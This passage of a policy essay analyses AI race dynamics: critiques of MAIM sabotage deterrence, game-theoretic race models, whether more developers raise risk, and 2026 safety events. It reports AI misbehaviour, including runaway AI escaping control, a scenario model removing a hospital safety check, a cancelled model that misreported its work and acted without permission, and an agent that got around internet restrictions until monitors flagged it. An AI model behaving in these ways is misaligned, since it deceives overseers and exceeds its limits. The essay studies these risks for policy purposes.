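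Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If its rivals specifically threatened to attack a recursion, it might choose a slower and less dangerous method. And if it rejected inspections and carried on despite several rounds of sabotage, other governments would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Most of these benefits come from slowing a project down rather than deterring it. The stronger measures are effectively the penalty in the calculation above, and the threat is weak without them.

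A delay could still be valuable if developers used the time to make AI safer, but a team that has lost six months to sabotage and fears another attack has a strong reason to cut corners when it restarts. The state behind the sabotage may also gain a competitive advantage from the delay. Recent estimates put Chinese models two to nine months behind American ones, so a six-month delay could eliminate much of the American lead. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks China would probably be willing to limit its own development in return for an American slowdown, which would make its demand much easier to accept.

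Sabotage also has to happen before a runaway AI escapes. Destroying the developer's data centre would not remove copies already on other people's computers, and it might deprive the developer of the machines it needed to run a counter-system.

### A prize too large to give up

Unlike nuclear war, which benefits nobody, superintelligence might bring enormous wealth as well as military power. If the value of success in the example rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises from 91% to 99%, and a penalty of 5 lowers it only to 94%. Rivals would need a penalty of 59 to bring it back down to 62.5%. If leaders thought the value of success was unlimited, no finite penalty would deter them as long as they saw any chance of success.

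Hendrycks and Khoja consider a state that pursues superintelligence at all costs, though they don't discuss an unlimited prize. They say rivals could still slow such a state down, but they doubt that any state would act this way if it expected a robust response. That seems right about most governments, which have a lot to lose and rarely risk everything on one project. But a government that isn't reckless could still find a 10% chance of a huge prize attractive.

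The value of winning also depends on whether the winner would keep control of its AI. Suppose a state thinks success is worth 10 if it controls its superintelligence and −20 if it doesn't, and that it has a 30% chance of losing control. A project that nobody stops is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The state is now deterred if the chance of sabotage is above 50%, or above 14% with the penalty of 5. Convincing leaders that their own AI might escape could therefore deter them more than a large increase in the chance of sabotage would. Delaney lists making rivals more aware of the dangers as one of the policies that anyone who favours MAIM should support.

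Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could still come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### Whether strikes would start a war

The RAND commentary's most serious charge is that MAIM would make war more likely. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. If leaders believed the threat anyway, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" for signs of a breakthrough that nobody can clearly define. A state that expected an attack would also have a reason to build a superintelligence faster, since it might be able to block the attack.

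Delaney is less sure that the threat is empty. Computing power is still concentrated in fairly few places, and hardening or dispersing it would take time and money. He also thinks a few nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere could set American AI back by years. Vermeer's figure of about 100,000 square kilometres for a strong pulse suggests that covering the contiguous United States would take some 80 explosions, though fewer might bring down much of the power grid. Either way, a state that used nuclear weapons to delay a computing project would risk a nuclear reply.

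Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They also expect opinion to change as security officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that frightened states would still attack without agreed steps and warnings, but would communicate less. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

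Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives some support to the forecast in this reply. He models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In an example with invented payoffs, each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a state that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state gets more by sabotaging, so both end up with 1.

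In Root's versions of the game, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of attacking first all make the rivalry worse. The two sides have reason to cooperate only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both, such as misaligned AI. His result fits MAIM as a forecast better than as advice. MAIM is supposed to produce restraint because both sides fear sabotage, but in Root's basic game both sides sabotage each other.

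Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Those leaders might think differently if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. The Cuban missile crisis showed that the United States would risk nuclear war to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody had planned to attack a data centre.

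People may become more aggressive if they believe the first country to have an AGI will gain a lasting advantage. In a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, which Smith and colleagues describe, participants considered how the United States should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who held this belief favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the usual government procedures that might catch a false alarm.

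Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the danger comes from the race and not from their name for it. Clear warnings and a preference for mild sabotage would be safer than improvised attacks, but that doesn't mean governments should promise to attack. A public commitment makes it harder for leaders to hold back when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually will be with AI.

### Preparing to live with a rival's progress

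Some of the critics would rather make an attack unnecessary. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, has since helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep the country's options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

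Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, goes further towards reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and population against all AI-related threats. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards because it relies on first strikes that work, whereas nuclear peace relied on each side knowing that a first strike would fail.

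MAIM and the resilience strategies therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Under MAIM, they should be remote, visible and open to attack, whereas Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor a project and stop it without missiles. In the example above, if Mazarr's measures cut the chance of successful sabotage from 73% to 50%, even a penalty of 5 would no longer deter the state.

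For someone worried about runaways, relying on poor security for deterrence has a serious drawback. If foreign spies can easily enter a company, they can also steal its weights, and its own AI may find it easier to escape from its networks. Dispersal would also make a runaway harder to shut down, because a government would have more sites to find and switch off. Stronger security at a limited number of known sites, with inspectors allowed in, would avoid both problems, but it requires a kind of agreement that isn't guaranteed under either strategy.

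Mazarr's case depends on AI developing gradually. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment gives one country complete control. Discoveries would still need to be tested and products manufactured. If he is right, MAIM addresses a danger that is unlikely to arise. But if a recursion does produce a sudden jump, promises and stronger infrastructure might not be enough to reassure a state that is falling behind. He acknowledges that a single clear threshold could change leaders' thinking.

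Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself. They say that a country that joins may be overtaken by a rival, that the race may lead to war, and that people may lose control of AI. They think losing control could be far worse than the other two outcomes, because everyone would lose, including the country that finished first. A race leaves less time for safety research, makes rivals less willing to share what they learn, and rewards developers who relax their precautions.

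Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of misalignment is a reason for the United States to build a large lead and then use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China wouldn't attack in the meantime and that the American government would use the lead for safety. They find little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

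They also doubt that states can rely on restricting AI for ever. Better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. That would undermine MAIM as well, because there would no longer be a few large data centres to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that they are only trying to gain some years, but if this argument is right, MAIM can work only until such algorithms exist.

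Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research, which a country can begin without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing methods for aligning AI could work the same way, since no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But it would remove only one of the two reasons for sabotage, because a rival that could reliably control a superintelligence might frighten its neighbours even more.

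## Whether more developers make a runaway more likely

Rival AIs can check a runaway only if several developers have systems of similar strength, which is why OpenAI's founders wanted many AIs. But evenly matched developers are also competing, and one in a hurry may skip the precautions that would have kept its AI under control. Adding developers could therefore increase both the number of systems able to check a runaway and the number of runaways.

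### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this worry, in which *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

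A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When *μ* is large, the teams are usually far apart in capability, and skipping precautions gains them little.

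The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, and a win is worth 0.4 more to it than a rival's win, so it gains 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. But it already had a 20% chance of winning, and its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, so it also loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. These cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. If all five had started at 0.8, the same cut would have gained a team 0.004 and lost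 it only 0.002, so they would have kept cutting.

Adding teams encourages more recklessness because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by taking risks that matter only if it wins. With only two teams and the other numbers unchanged, both choose complete safety.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble, while strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety is its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*, again up to 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With *μ* = 2, the chances of disaster are as follows:

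| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If *μ* is 6, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. When everyone's capability is public, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 19%, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race.

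These percentages illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. A lone team in the model would choose complete safety, because it has nobody to beat and knows how to make its AI safe. A real developer without rivals might still be careless or lack that knowledge.

The model also ends when the first AI appears, so it leaves out the chance that a rival's AI could contain the first. Suppose that five teams could sometimes contain a disaster but two never could. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, five teams would be safer than two only if they contained more than 38% of the disasters they caused.

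On the other hand, in the model only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas several real developers might each build a dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues say that a race between powers that each accept a substantial risk is like Russian roulette played by the whole world. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one losing control would be 41%.

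### What later models changed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the original model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. Two states compete, and a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)), where e is the mathematical constant. A higher *m* makes a small lead more decisive. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's chances of winning by more.

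This changes the conclusion about information. Armstrong and colleagues found that at high enmity, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is usually more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only when small leads are very decisive. In their example with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous until *m* reaches about 6.

Both dangers arose during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, it had 40. Better information would have removed much of the reason to hurry. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them to a satellite, and they sped up a programme that President Eisenhower had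 not treated as urgent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides built and tested powerful AIs. Each state then cuts its own safety further, because its rival gets part of the benefit of its precautions. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, the level of safety they choose can be 45% lower than if only the winner's counted. This version is closer than the original model to a world with several advanced AIs.

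A large lead isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when a state that is behind will use a risky technology. If the rivalry is moderate, that state waits until it has caught up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap increases the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. This is presumably because a gamble is then the weaker side's best hope.

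Racing may also leave a country worse off than pausing. In the model behind *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins is certain to avoid it. A catastrophe gives both countries a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the advantage of winning. Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, and racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If its rival pauses, a country gains by racing only if *W* is above 0.525. If its rival races, it gains by racing whenever *W* is above about 0.265. Between those values, each country does best to copy the other, so they could end up both racing or both pausing.

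Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI. There is a risk of disaster, which would end both companies' profits, whenever the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If *λ* is the effective rate of disaster from racing, the outcomes are:

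- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a policy of always racing no longer pays, and the companies can keep to a safe pace.
- In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* is between them at 0.9. Both companies would do better at a safe pace. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits if it keeps racing, and 0.3396 if it slows down to let the rival catch up. Faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

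Secrecy makes it harder for companies to keep to a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a company can hide an internal model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues thought that knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger, but they were considering a single race, in which a team that learns its rival is close is tempted to skimp on safety. Openness can also reduce the danger, because a company that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too. This second effect probably matters more now, since the leading companies already know they are close but know little about each other's internal models.

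These later models change what the original model implied about information and leads, but they all have two players, so they don't test its result about the number of teams.

### Pressure, early release and variety

The AI Futures Project's scenario has three American companies a month apart. In its commentary, the project says such a close race puts companies under more pressure, leads them to release powerful models to the public earlier, and makes the models more varied.

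Competition pushes companies to spend more of their computing power on making AI more capable and less on keeping it under control. The lead author gave this effect little weight in the scenario, because the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, spends only 3% of its computing power on safety even in the earlier story, where it has no close American rival. This is a reasonable objection to the race models, since a developer that spends so little on safety without competition has little left to cut. But a developer can also take other precautions, such as delaying a model while it investigates a worrying test result, and that is much harder with a rival a month behind.

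Companies release models earlier because they need revenue to pay for more data centres. The lead author thinks releasing them earlier probably reduces the risk of losing control, since people see what AI can do and demand more scrutiny. In the scenario, one company's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. The public and the government are then more willing to act when evidence appears that a stronger model is misaligned.

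Events in 2026 suggest that early release gives only a partial warning. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

A greater variety of models raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is misaligned. If each developer has an independent 30% chance of building an aligned AI, a single developer has a 70% chance of building a misaligned one. With five developers, the chance of at least one misaligned AI rises to 99.8%, but the chance of at least one aligned AI, which people could use against it, rises from 30% to 83%.

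If competition lowers each developer's chance of producing an aligned AI to 20%, five developers have a 67% chance of producing at least one. They are safer than a single unhurried developer with a 30% chance only if aligned AIs would win at least 45% of their contests with misaligned ones. That is doubtful, given the advantages misaligned AIs have in a fight.

The calculation also assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that developers are likely to train their AIs in broadly similar ways, which could give every AI the same flaw. If all five developers succeeded or failed together, the chance of getting an aligned AI would be only 20%. Extra developers help most if they try different methods, as the fictional Elaris Labs does when it accepts slower progress to keep its model's reasoning readable.

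### One project or several

The simplest way to reduce the pressure is to have fewer developers. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to do this, and they also recommended building trust so that rivals care less about losing.

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness explains how a leading developer could use the extra time to make its AI safer. This may mean delaying the AI for tests or accepting that it runs less efficiently. A developer can do this and stay ahead only if its lead is larger than the resulting slowdown. If the precautions take six months, a developer that is four months ahead has to skip some of them or lose its lead. Publishing research and code helps rivals catch up, so openness can reduce the time the leader has for safety. But Bostrom also noted that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, and he favoured sharing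 safety methods much more than sharing everything.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered merging Western AGI projects into one. It found that a merger would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and that the effect on security was unclear. Forethought tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

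A single project would also weaken the safeguard that rival systems provide. If its AI escaped, the only system of comparable ability might be a copy of the runaway, probably with the same faults. Nobody outside the project could check its account of what happened.

Something similar could happen without a merger if one company got far enough ahead. Planned Obsolescence notes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and auditors and armed forces may come to depend on it too. While the leading companies have similarly capable systems, people can buy this protection from any of them. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become so large that no other company's system offers any protection. People might then have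 to rely entirely on the leading company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

The police and the armed forces would then depend on one company. If it had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, they would in effect be employing double agents. The company might also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop its own weapons. This dependence would be dangerous even without a misaligned AI. A government that needed the company's help against a runaway would have to accept its terms and could do little to check whose orders the AI it supplied was following.

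Keeping several companies at the same level would prevent this, but Planned Obsolescence notes that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe and that such a balance would be hard to arrange. It shows more interest in other measures, which would need a third party to verify that companies complied.

Using rivals as a safeguard doesn't require many of them. If each developer has an independent 30% chance of building an aligned AI, a second developer raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to 51%. A sixth raises it only from 83% to 88%, while adding to competitive pressure and creating another set of weights that thieves could steal. This favours having a few developers under common rules over a single project or an open race, if somebody can enforce the rules.

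### Restraint in 2026

Leading companies showed some restraint in autumn 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies' profits.

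Later that month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe, but it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily, which resembles the trade-off between safety and capability in the race models.

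OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company in a close race can still give up a more capable product because of alignment tests. But OpenAI gave up fairly little. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Customers also don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so safety and profit partly favored the same decision. Other companies kept developing their models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the cancelled model was due.

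Cancelling a release doesn't prevent an escape from inside the company either. OpenAI's decision to pause training on its most capable models is better evidence of restraint, since it slowed development. It paused after one of its agents found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and the pause was still in force when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident was minor compared with the Hugging Face break-in, so the company seems to have become more cautious over the summer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report that the company's leaders dismissed their staff's safety concerns some months before the break-ins started.

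On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

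Common safety rules are the right kind of response to a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if every team raises its safety by the same amount, the chance of disaster falls and no team loses its place. But each team could then gain by secretly lowering its own safety again, so the rules need enforcement.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The accord has no legal force, though its text includes the possibility that governments might later turn the measures into law. Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators, so the accord may have changed little, at least for them.

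The accord also doesn't cover every developer. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and no Chinese developer is a party to it. The accord's four steps don't require any company to slow its AI development.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. A competitor could easily see a missed deadline, but it would find it much harder to tell whether an auditor had looked at a company's strongest internal model, which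 is what it would most need to know before slowing down itself.
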